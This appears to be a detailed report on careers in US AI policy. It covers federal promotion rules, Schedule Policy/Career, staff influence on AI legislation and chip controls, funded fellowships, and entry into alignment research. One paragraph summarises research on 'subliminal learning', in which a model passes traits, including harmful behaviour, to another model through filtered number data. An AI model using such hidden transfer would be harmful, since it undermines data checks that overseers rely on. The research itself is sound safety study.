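Hardly anyone climbs this fast. A *career ladder* is a job that an agency advertises at several grades at once, such as GS-9 to GS-12, so that a manager can promote the holder up to the top grade without a new competition. In her first few years, the analyst needs only good work and a willing manager to be promoted. After that, she typically has to compete for a new job and show that she has the skills for it, as the Partnership for Public Service (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for better government, explained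 to OPM. Somebody has to leave or the office has to grow, and she has to beat the other applicants.

If she spends three years instead of one at each of GS-13, GS-14 and GS-15, she enters the SES at 36.

### The end of time-in-grade

Congress created the rule in 1950 to keep the temporary Korean War expansion from permanently filling the government with high-grade employees. The law expired in 1978, but the restriction survived in regulations. OPM's *Elimination of Time-in-Grade* (2026), the proposal that led to the change, recounts earlier attempts to abolish it in the 1990s and in 2008. The 2008 attempt produced a final rule, but the government withdrew it the following year before it took effect.

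This time OPM completed the repeal of time-in-grade, publishing a final rule on 19 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Final rules normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, so someone who starts work in 2027 will probably never have to serve the 52 weeks.

The change helps a new graduate very little. OPM has kept its qualification standards, so the GS-9 analyst still needs a year of GS-9-level work to qualify for GS-11, unless she has enough further education. The ages in the table therefore stay about the same.

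People whose experience exceeds their grade gain more from the change. A GS-9 analyst who spends a year doing a former colleague's GS-11 work could qualify for a GS-12 vacancy, whereas the old rule would have required her to serve a year at GS-11 first. An engineer who accepted a low grade to get into government could also move up sooner, although the old rule never stopped employees from applying for higher jobs that were open to the public.

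The 1950 law also covered General Schedule jobs in the excepted service, but the regulations that stayed in force after it ended applied only to the competitive service and didn't cover movement within a pay band. Many AI jobs, including those at CAISI, were therefore already partly free of time-in-grade rules. OPM cites a pay-band experiment at China Lake, a Navy site in California, where staff at first advanced more slowly than people on the General Schedule, so managers apparently didn't use their greater freedom to promote quickly.

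The Partnership for Public Service supports abolishing the promotion rule but warns that removing it "does not change agency practice". It also asks how managers will identify people ready for promotion if OPM pushes them to give nearly everyone the middle performance rating. In *OPM is ending a promotion rule*, Tarquinii (2026) draws on experience as a federal HR chief to argue that managers should pay closer attention to who gets the assignments that make people competitive. An analyst who spends the year scheduling meetings may have less to show a selection panel than a colleague who writes the first draft of a chip rule.

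### How old senior officials are

The best figures on length of service date from 1996, when SES members averaged 51.9 years of age and 22.8 years of government service, according to OPM's *The Fact Book* (1997). The average member had therefore joined the government at about 29.

These averages cover everyone in the SES, including people who joined long ago, so they overstate the time it takes to get in. If the average member had already been in the SES for five years, they would have entered at 47, after about 18 years of service. Someone who started work at 24 in January 2027 and took equally long would enter at 42, in about 2045. A strong performer would reach a GS-15 post some years earlier, perhaps in their mid-to-late thirties, but that is a guess based on the grade structure.

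There is little sign that people are reaching senior posts faster. OPM's *SES Member Profile* puts the average age of senior executives at 53 in June 2010. People aged 60 or over made up 12 per cent of senior executives in 1998 and 27 per cent in 2022, according to Government Executive's *The Senior Executive Service is becoming less white and male* (2023). Officials who stay longer hold posts that younger ones might have filled. Some of the ageing may also come from agencies hiring older people.

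The SES, the top tier of the civil service, is also small. It had 6,647 members in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senior Executive Service*, in a workforce of about two million. Most people who join at GS-9 will never enter the SES, however long they stay, and few SES posts deal mainly with AI.

### How appointees get there sooner

A political appointee doesn't need a year at each grade, or any previous time in government. In 2015, about 4 per cent of the SES were under 40, and most of those were political appointees, according to Government Executive's *How Old Is the Senior Executive Service?* (2015). Since appointees can hold at most a tenth of SES posts, at least a fifth of appointees were under 40, compared with roughly 2 per cent of career members. The gap is too large to be the result of rounding, but the data are more than a decade old.

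An appointed deputy assistant secretary has often already worked for ten or fifteen years in Congress, a law firm, industry, the armed forces or an earlier administration. White House directors, who handle one subject for the National Security Council or a similar body, tend to have somewhat less experience, and many are career officials on loan. No rule sets a minimum age for either job. Ben Buchanan, for instance, had a doctorate and several years of research experience at Harvard and Georgetown when he joined the White House in 2021, and by 2023 he was its special adviser on AI.

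The appointee's path is quicker largely because appointees build their reputations outside government, where they don't have to wait for a vacancy at the next grade. But it also depends on events they can't control, such as elections. A 35-year-old export control expert whose party has just lost the presidency may have to wait four or eight years, and by then a younger rival may have the same expertise and better contacts.

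### Five careers in AI policy

Elham Tabassi's career comes closest to the ordinary civil service path. She joined NIST in 1999 and worked for years on fingerprints and other biometrics, then led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. In February 2024, after about 25 years at NIST, she became chief technology officer of the new AI Safety Institute. She had already held responsible posts by then, and the institute hadn't existed for most of those 25 years.

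Jason Matheny rose much faster inside government. He worked in public health and founded a nonprofit for research on cultured meat in 2004. He joined the intelligence research agency IARPA as a programme manager in 2009 and became its director six years later, in 2015. But programme managers at IARPA start several levels above a GS-9, with their own research budgets. Matheny left IARPA in 2018, founded a think tank at Georgetown University in 2019, and moved to the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. He left a year later to run RAND.

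Michael Kratsios rose to a senior post within five years of entering government. He graduated from Princeton in 2008, worked in banking and investment, and became chief of staff at Thiel Capital, the investor Peter Thiel's firm. In 2017, aged 30, he joined the White House as deputy chief technology officer. The Senate confirmed him as chief technology officer in August 2019, about two and a half years after he entered government and about eleven years after he started his first job out of college. In 2020 he also became the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering. He spent the Biden years at the AI company Scale AI and returned to government in 2025 as director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

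Dean Ball became a senior policy adviser at the White House in April 2025, fifteen months after he started a newsletter on AI. He already had a decade of think tank experience by then. He worked on state and local policy at the Manhattan Institute from 2014, ran a foundation devoted to Calvin Coolidge, and then joined the Hoover Institution. At the White House he helped draft the AI Action Plan, and he left in August 2025.

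Paul Christiano, a technical researcher, finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2017, worked on alignment at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. In April 2024 the Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him beside Tabassi. It took him seven years from his doctorate to reach the leadership team, and Tabassi 25 years from joining NIST.

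All five people reached senior posts. Leaving out those who tried and failed makes fast careers look more common than they are, and the counts of senior officials' degrees have the same problem. Four of the five also entered government well above GS-9, so their careers are a poor guide to what a 24-year-old analyst can expect.

### Three months as CAISI director

A senior post can end in less time than it took to reach. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, had worked on economic policy in the Obama and Biden White Houses. The Commerce Department announced her appointment in February 2024, and she left a year later, shortly after Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025).

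In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the renamed office. Burns was still a doctoral student in late 2022, so he would have become its director within four years. During his onboarding, the department instead picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) noted in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

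Fall had the long government record that Burns lacked, but he resigned on 20 July after three months. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department gave no reason and made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head. Raman had been at NIST only since June. The department said it would announce a permanent head in the coming weeks.

How long the job might last therefore matters to anyone planning for it. Kelly's year was long enough to set up an office and hire its first leaders. Three months is barely enough for a budget discussion, and a new director may have spent longer than that on vetting forms and negotiations before starting. Staff also have to explain their work to each new director, which slows decisions about their projects and promotions.

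### How often the climb breaks

About 387,000 people left the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026. FedManager reported a lower figure of 317,000 for 2025, probably because the two counts cover slightly different periods and groups of staff. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that federal science agencies lost nearly 118,000 employees between September 2024 and February 2026.

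*Under Trump 2.0, new feds make a quick exit* (Bogardus, 2026) reports GAO's finding that about 19 per cent of probationary employees, who are usually in their first year, left 11 agencies in 2025, compared with 15 per cent of all staff. Nearly 79 per cent of those who left did so voluntarily, but that figure counts people who took the government's offer to resign later and stay on the payroll in the meantime, including any who took it because they expected to lose their jobs anyway.

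About 18 per cent of the probationers who left did so involuntarily, through firings, layoffs or expired appointments. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the mass firings unlawful and ordered agencies to correct the personnel records of those affected. The government appealed, and the appeals court heard the case on 28 August 2026, according to AFGE (2026), the largest federal employees' union and one of the plaintiffs. A corrected record helps people applying for other government jobs, but it doesn't restore the year they lost.

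If 19 per cent of an entry class left in its first year and 15 per cent of the remainder left in each of the next four, about 42 per cent would still be in government after five years, the time the analyst needs to reach GS-15 on the fastest path. Since 2025 was an exceptional year, the share who stay is probably higher for people starting now. Some of those who leave will also come back, perhaps at a higher grade.

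About 7 per cent of federal workers are under 30, and the median age is 47, according to OPM's *Demographics* (2026). GAO (2026) found that 41 per cent of OPM's own employees under 30 left between December 2024 and March 2026, while the agency's headcount fell by 35 per cent. OPM launched a programme to attract early-career workers to government in March 2026.

### Schedule Policy/Career

Until recently, a career official who reached GS-15 also had strong protection against dismissal. Trump has removed that protection for some officials by creating *Schedule Policy/Career*, a category for career posts that influence policy. Agencies can fire people in these posts at will. The category revives Schedule F, a plan from the end of his first term. He ordered the change on his first day back in office, and OPM issued the detailed rule in February 2026.

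On 3 June 2026, Trump moved about 8,000 employees into the new Schedule Policy/Career category, far fewer than the 50,000 that OPM had first estimated. In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, Bednar (2026) counted more than 4,800 positions across 54 major agencies, with Commerce among the five departments that had the most. Kupor, the OPM director, said 97 per cent of the positions were at GS-15 or above. Most of the lower-graded positions, at GS-13 and GS-14, were at the White House budget office, where the order covered 137 positions in a staff of 518.

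People in these posts can no longer appeal a firing, demotion or suspension to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that hears federal employment cases. The posts still count as career jobs, and OPM says its rule bans loyalty tests and political discrimination. Critics answer that a ban does little to protect someone who can't appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* says agencies must generally still follow competitive hiring standards when they fill these posts.

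Opponents have filed several lawsuits to overturn the scheme. They argue that the law's exemption for policy-making posts was meant for political appointees, and that the government can't take away job protections without notice and a hearing. Bednar thinks the administration may have started with a small, senior group to win in court and expand later. One case was still pending on 28 October, when the advocacy group Justice Connection (2026), in *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights*, described the brief it had filed and asked for a quick decision. The policy has been in force in the meantime. In August, Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that the State Department was looking for more posts to move.

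The analyst keeps ordinary job protections through most of her climb and may lose them around the time she gets real authority. An official who expects to be fired for objecting to a policy may be less willing to use that authority. Some people will prefer to stay at GS-14, which would leave more senior posts open to those who don't mind the risk.

### Do vacancies speed up promotion?

When an experienced official leaves and the agency fills the job from within, several people can move up. If a GS-15 division chief retires, a GS-14 can become chief and a GS-13 can take the GS-14's job. Senior departures were already rising before the cuts. More than 900 SES members left government in 2022, and nearly two-thirds of the members serving in 2020 were due to become eligible to retire by 2025.

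Staff cannot be promoted into a senior post that their agency has abolished. OPM eliminated ten of its own offices, and staffing in its office for workforce policy and innovation fell by 45 per cent between fiscal 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, the director's office grew by 79 per cent and the general counsel's by 21 per cent as they took over work from elsewhere. After the cuts, a policy analyst at OPM had fewer senior posts to apply for, though a junior lawyer's prospects may have improved.

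Cuts can also increase competition for the remaining posts. Laid-off staff with years of experience apply for the same vacancies, sometimes with priority. Agencies may temporarily fill a senior post with someone who already has another job, as Commerce did at CAISI. Junior staff then do harder work for the same pay, although the end of the time-in-grade requirement makes it easier for them to use that experience to get promoted later.

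Faster promotion is most likely where an office has lost its senior people but still has money and political support. This may be true of AI offices, since the administration keeps giving them new tasks. Departures alone don't show that promotion has sped up. Across the government, they probably led to more positions being eliminated than opened for promotion, because agencies made only about one hire for every five people who left in 2025. An analyst choosing between two offices would learn more by asking how many of each office's GS-13s became GS-14s in the past two years.

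## How much can junior and mid-level staff influence AI policy?

Junior and mid-level staff can change what an AI policy covers and how it works, but they rarely choose its direction. Most of their influence comes from doing work that senior officials have no time for. A GS-13 analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security can't approve a chip rule, for instance, but she may write the definition that determines which chips it covers.

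### How staff affect a policy

*Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) says that most bills start with legislative staff in one or more offices, although lobbyists sometimes give them a text to adapt. People who comment on a draft usually suggest changes instead of starting again, so the drafter's choices tend to survive unless somebody objects. The same is true of agency directives and rules.

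Staff also write the memos that list their bosses' options. An analyst might offer three performance limits for exported chips and leave out a complete ban, and a busy superior may pick one of the three without asking what is missing. In Congress, the chief of staff or legislative director usually turns the available information into a recommendation, according to *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018). Even the most junior staff contribute by logging every call, letter and email, and senior aides said they often used the totals when advising a member how to vote.

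Committee staff organise hearings and suggest witnesses to the chair. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks from AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Whoever proposed the witnesses affected what Romney heard, even though the chair made the final decision.

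When several offices want to support a bill, their staff, mostly senior aides, negotiate the wording and leave only the hardest disputes to the members. In a 2013 farewell speech, where praise tends to be generous, Senator Mitch McConnell credited his departing deputy chief of staff, Rohit Kumar, with making possible three major deals with then Vice President Joe Biden. Agency staff do similar work when they settle other departments' comments on a draft.

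Finally, staff decide details that their superiors may never read, such as definitions, exemptions and start dates. Members of Congress have to take positions on hundreds or thousands of proposals, many of them obscure. Presidential orders can also leave large gaps for agency staff to fill, as Trump's June 2026 order did by not defining "covered frontier models".

The table gives a rough guide to when people start doing each kind of work.

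| Work | In Congress | In an agency |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Legislative assistant | GS-9 or GS-11 for parts, GS-12 or GS-13 for a whole document |
| Options memo | Legislative assistant drafts, legislative director recommends | GS-12 or GS-13 |
| Choosing witnesses or outside experts | Committee professional staff | GS-13, mostly for workshops and reviews |
| Negotiating text | Legislative assistant on small points, legislative director or committee counsel on large ones | GS-13 or GS-14, with disputes going to GS-15 and above |
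| Technical details | Legislative assistant or committee specialist | GS-12 and above, or a technical specialist |

Junior staff have much more influence in some offices than in others. 80,000 Hours says some congressional offices are strictly hierarchical, while others let junior staff write legislation and lead meetings.

### The October 2022 chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Senior officials set the direction. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies. Until then the policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

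Officials then had to define an advanced chip. Their rule applied to chips that met thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing performance but a data speed of 400 gigabytes a second, which made it legal to export. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data speed threshold and added one for performance relative to the chip's size. For about a year, a single technical threshold had left a large gap in a policy that the national security adviser had announced himself.

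The published rule doesn't identify the person who chose the figure of 600, but the sources of some of the ideas are easier to document. Saif Khan co-wrote papers on chip export controls at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then joined the National Security Council staff under Biden. The public record of his papers and his job doesn't show which parts of the rule he wrote or changed.

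Other evidence comes from people describing their own influence. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". The timing is consistent with his claim, since the revised chip rules came out that month and Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. But "informed" could mean that RAND supplied a crucial number or that an official read one of its papers. Matheny also had an incentive to tell his staff that their work mattered.

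### The GAIN AI Act

In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. His office had already worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act.

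A Horizon Institute fellow worked in Banks's office while it was drafting those letters. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but the office didn't reply. The office's work on the letters and the bill is documented, but the fellow's part in the bill is unknown. Horizon has made slightly stronger claims about other fellows. Its profile of one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee mentions work "supporting export controls", but doesn't identify any provision she wrote.

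Nvidia lobbied against the bill, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final defence act in December 2025. The staff who drafted the bill had little control over that decision, however good their drafting was.

### Research on congressional staff

Kao and Ji provide the most direct estimate of what staff contribute, using House payroll records from 2016 to 2022. They followed about 2,800 staff who changed offices, out of roughly 15,000. If an office produces more bills after an aide arrives, and the aide's old office produces fewer, the aide probably deserves some of the credit. With enough moves, researchers can separate the effect of the staff from that of the member.

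Kao and Ji divided offices into those that produced more bills than the median and those that produced fewer. Staff accounted for at least 40 per cent of the difference between the two groups. For bills that got out of committee or passed the House, their share was 20 to 25 per cent, perhaps because committee staff and party leaders take over at those stages. For bills that became law, it was again about 40 per cent.

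Those shares are for whole teams, which had 13 people on average. Dividing 40 per cent equally gives each person about 3 per cent, though a legislative assistant presumably contributes more to bills than someone who handles constituents' passport problems. The share attributed to staff also includes any help from lobbyists who follow them between offices. The estimate is based on the number of bills, so it doesn't capture the work of an aide who improved one definition in an important AI bill.

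*The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017) looks for staff influence by comparing House members who had employed the same aide, using data from 1997 to 2010. If aides take their methods and opinions with them when they change offices, these members should resemble each other more than their party, seniority and other characteristics would predict.

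The resemblance was real but small. One outcome was a legislative effectiveness score, which averages about 1 and reflects how many bills a member sponsors, how important they are and how far they get. A member's predicted score was 0.043 higher when the members linked to them through senior aides scored one point higher (95 per cent credible interval 0.0095 to 0.096). When Montgomery and Nyhan also counted links through legislative assistants and other policy staff, the figure fell to 0.013 and the interval included zero.

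Voting records showed the opposite pattern. Links through senior aides alone had no detectable effect, but links through senior and policy staff together had an estimated effect of 0.028, with an interval that excluded zero. A legislative assistant may therefore have more effect on how a member votes than on whether the member's bills advance. The effect is still tiny compared with those of party and district.

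Members may also hire from offices that already resemble their own. To check for this, Montgomery and Nyhan repeated the analysis with lower-level staff, whom they didn't expect to affect votes or bills, and found no reliable link, which supports their interpretation. But for senior aides whom two members would share only later, the estimate for effectiveness was 0.027, with an interval that included both zero and their main result. They advise caution about treating the results as entirely causal. The pattern may also not hold elsewhere. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who share personal staff don't consistently vote more alike.

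In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and his co-authors asked senior aides to estimate the share of their constituents who supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. About 91 per cent of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. An experiment that hid individual answers so that aides could be honest found that about 45 per cent had changed their minds about legislation after a group donated to their boss. In another experiment, aides thought letters from businesses were more representative of constituents than letters from ordinary people.

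Only 101 people from 91 offices took part, a response rate of 9.6 per cent. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues say they didn't measure the effect of staff on policy. Nearly all the people they approached were chiefs of staff or legislative directors, so the results provide little direct evidence about junior aides. But they suggest that the senior staff who check an assistant's memo may not notice if it gets public opinion wrong.

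Several studies link experienced staff to better results, which is not encouraging for newcomers. Kao and Ji summarise work by Crosson and colleagues, who found that experienced aides helped new members and committee chairs but not the average member, and by Ommundsen, who found higher output on committees with experienced staff. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) cites a similar correlation for members' own offices. But effective members may simply attract experienced people. In 1995 the House abolished legislative service organisations, through which groups of members shared staff. This sudden cut offers a better test because it didn't depend on whom each member chose to hire. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes a study of what the organisations' former leaders lost.

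Influence is harder to study in agencies, where a published rule doesn't list the people who drafted it. 80,000 Hours interviewed federal employees, and most of those at mid-level and above could give an example of having a large positive effect, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars. They said they more often helped by stopping a policy that would have done unintended harm. The organisation couldn't verify these stories, and claims about stopped policies are especially hard to check because there is no final text to examine.

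### Reasons to doubt that junior staff matter

Elected members and senior appointees set the direction and choose staff who will follow it. Kao and Ji found that House members account for most of the left-right difference between the parties' bills, while staff mainly moderate the more extreme offices within each party. An assistant who favours licensing AI developers is unlikely to persuade a member who campaigned against regulation.

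Staff are also replaceable. Kao and Ji found that one aide can largely make up for another in the same office. Estimating a person's influence therefore means comparing what they did with what the runner-up for the job would have done. If the runner-up would have written almost the same memo, the choice between them mattered little, even if the memo was important.

Leaders can also undo the work quickly. On the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind Biden's rule on worldwide exports of AI chips, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. But some staff work outlasts such reversals. The Commerce Department's AI testing office survived the revocation of Biden's order, with a new name and different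 duties.

### When staff matter most

Junior staff can influence policy more when the subject is new, because there is no earlier bill to copy and the parties may not have settled positions. On less partisan issues, Kao and Ji attribute about 80 per cent of the ideological differences between offices to staff. They didn't study AI separately, but cooperation between Banks and Warren suggests that parts of AI policy don't follow party lines.

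Junior and mid-level staff also gain influence from a shortage of experts. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members independent advice on science and technology. Six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, according to *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026). An aide with technical expertise may be the only person in the office who can tell whether a lobbyist's technical claim is true. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* says that technical expertise counts for more in agencies and think tanks than in most congressional jobs.

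Some experimental evidence suggests that information alone can change what legislators do. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* discusses a study in which the political scientist Adam Zelizer briefed state legislators on pending bills. The briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills, and the effect spread to colleagues who shared their offices. Cosponsoring a bill is a very small commitment for a legislator, so a briefing might do much less to change a difficult vote.

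A boss who pays little attention to AI leaves more decisions to staff, but may not push for the policy they write. A legislative assistant in that office can write almost any AI bill she likes, but it will probably never get out of committee. She would have more influence working for a committee chair who wants to pass an AI law and has no strong views on its technical sections.

These conditions were more common in 2022 than they are now. Cabinet members sit on the Super Intelligence Force, and AI companies have good reason to watch drafts closely. A newcomer in 2027 will probably have less influence over major questions, such as whether to license developers, but there will be more definitions and reporting forms to write as orders and agreements increase.

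### The dispute over funded fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, mainly through the Horizon Institute. Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Fortune (2023) described this as covert influence, although Horizon listed the fellows on its website.

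Critics objected to both the arrangement and the ideas they thought it promoted. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and the organisation had given OpenAI a $30 million grant. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect those companies from competitors and that a focus on distant catastrophes would draw attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

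Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity. Open Philanthropy's spokesman denied any financial motive and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the largest companies most.

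The two sides also disagreed about how much power fellows have. Open Philanthropy said on its website that fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and educating members. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson told Politico that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's said his had little involvement in AI policy. A recruiter has reason to make the job sound important, while a senator's office has reason to play it down.

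The licensing plan shows how hard it is to tell how much influence staff have. In April 2023 Alstott, the RAND researcher, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. By that autumn Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had published a framework that included licensing. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also urged Congress to license developers, so the senators could have got the idea from several people. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow had worked on the framework.

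Fellows may be less replaceable than ordinary staff, since an office without a fellow funded by the Horizon Institute for Public Service might have had nobody to cover AI in depth. This strengthens the critics' case, because a funder can influence which subjects an office works on by paying for certain kinds of expert, without giving anyone instructions.

But funders gain only limited influence by placing fellows, because the host office can reject anything a fellow writes and other funders can send fellows too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed AI fellows in Congress with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Industry lobbying also grew. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta against strict rules for advanced models. Representative Ted Lieu, who had called himself "freaked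 out" by such models a year earlier, said he would need evidence of a specific threat before legislating.

The argument came up again in November 2025, when the Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split makes it harder to call the programme partisan, but Stretton's objection was about the funders' interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

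## How much faster is entry into technical alignment research?

Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to check that they do. A successful newcomer can be running their own projects within a year or two of applying, while an analyst who joins a federal agency at GS-9 needs at least three years to work as independently. But people admitted to the field's largest fellowship wait about as long to start work and get paid as the average federal recruit.

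### The usual route

Newcomers often begin by teaching themselves or taking a short course. They learn to build small neural networks and reproduce published experiments. They then apply to a programme in which an established researcher supervises a project for a few months. Afterwards they look for a job at an AI company or a nonprofit, a grant for independent work, or a place in a doctoral programme.

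*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post on an online forum, sorts AI safety programmes into four stages. The first is self-study, hackathons and other activities that anyone can start right away. The second is introductory courses, the third is programmes that offer a first research project or more advanced training, and the fourth is competitive fellowships, most of them full-time.

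ARENA, a five-week course in London, is in the third stage. Participants build a transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), then learn to examine a model's internal workings, train models by trial and error, and test what models can do. On average, they estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, about a month longer than the course.

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) and the Anthropic Fellows programme are both in the top stage. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, and in 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three. In the Anthropic programme, Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one to develop with a mentor.

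| Programme | Length | Support | Latest applicants and acceptance rate | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | 2,203 applicants, 5.7% received offers | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | A stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Not stated | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time |
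| ARENA | 5 weeks | Housing | 571 applicants, 5% to 6% accepted | 6 of 26 had full-time jobs arranged by the end |

The MATS terms are for the winter 2027 cohort, and the MATS acceptance rate is for summer 2026. ARENA's rate is a range because its report gives both 30 offers and 35 people selected.

People who can't leave a job or family for months have fewer choices. One is a 14-week part-time course. TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* describes it as an answer to talented people being "locked out" of full-time fellowships overseas.

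### What happens to alumni

Each organisation in the table measured its own results. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave the 80 per cent figure while asking for donations, and added that 10 per cent of those alumni had founded AI safety organisations or teams.

A survey that MATS ran in the third quarter of 2025 is of limited use because only 123 of roughly 450 alumni responded, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part. The written summary also conflicts with the table. The share of respondents working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80 per cent or more in the summary, but at least 83 per cent for every cohort in the table. For one cohort of 18 respondents, the table shows 94 per cent at a safety organisation and 100 per cent at a leading AI company, so either the categories overlap or somebody coded the answers wrongly.

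The clearest evidence on how long it takes to find work comes from an earlier group of MATS scholars who stayed on for an extension after the main programme in 2024. MATS reported that 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing, and that 17 per cent had found no job by December 2024. A third were doing independent research, 22 per cent were pursuing a doctorate and only 6 per cent worked at technical safety organisations. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

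Anthropic's figure of over 35 per cent suggests that fellows now have a better chance of joining a leading company, at least if that company runs the fellowship. Anthropic watches each fellow work for four months before deciding whom to hire. The two groups are too different to show how much the wider job market has improved.

The six jobs held by ARENA participants are weak evidence of the course's effect, because all six people had them before it began. Six other participants were in hiring processes when it ended, two of them as a direct result of spending five weeks in a shared office with AI safety organisations. Eight of the 26 participants also had work or research experience in the field before they arrived.

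### Why researchers become independent sooner

A researcher can publish work that an employer can judge directly. Anthropic says over 65 per cent of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. In one project, fellows studied *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided that both had started from the same base model. The effect persisted after strict filtering of the data, and harmful behaviour could also spread this way.

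An employer can read a paper like that, rerun the experiment and question the fellow about it. A junior analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security may write an equally good definition for a chip rule, but the rule won't carry her name, so her next employer has to rely on her grade, references and own account of what she did.

Alignment researchers don't need a licence, and few of their employers require a security clearance. No rule sets how much experience a person needs at one level before moving to the next, so a nonprofit can put someone in charge of a project six months after hiring them. By contrast, an agency filling a GS-13 job has to find someone with a year of work at the GS-12 level.

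Faster selection explains less of the difference. A private employer can make an offer within weeks because it doesn't have to advertise for a set period or rank everyone who applies. But the training programmes recruit in batches and aren't especially quick. ARENA closed applications on 8 March 2026, gave candidates a coding test and interviews, and announced decisions on 15 April, 38 days later. OPM's model allows an agency 34 days to assess applicants, interview the best and get an answer to a tentative offer.

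### Competition, skills and visas

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 dropped out. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, leaving 1,991. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria, and 804 got through to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 applicants; 126 received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

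MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in the summer of 2022, but competition has grown quickly since then. Other programmes are as selective as MATS is now. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, usually accepts around 3 per cent of applicants and says similar programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent.

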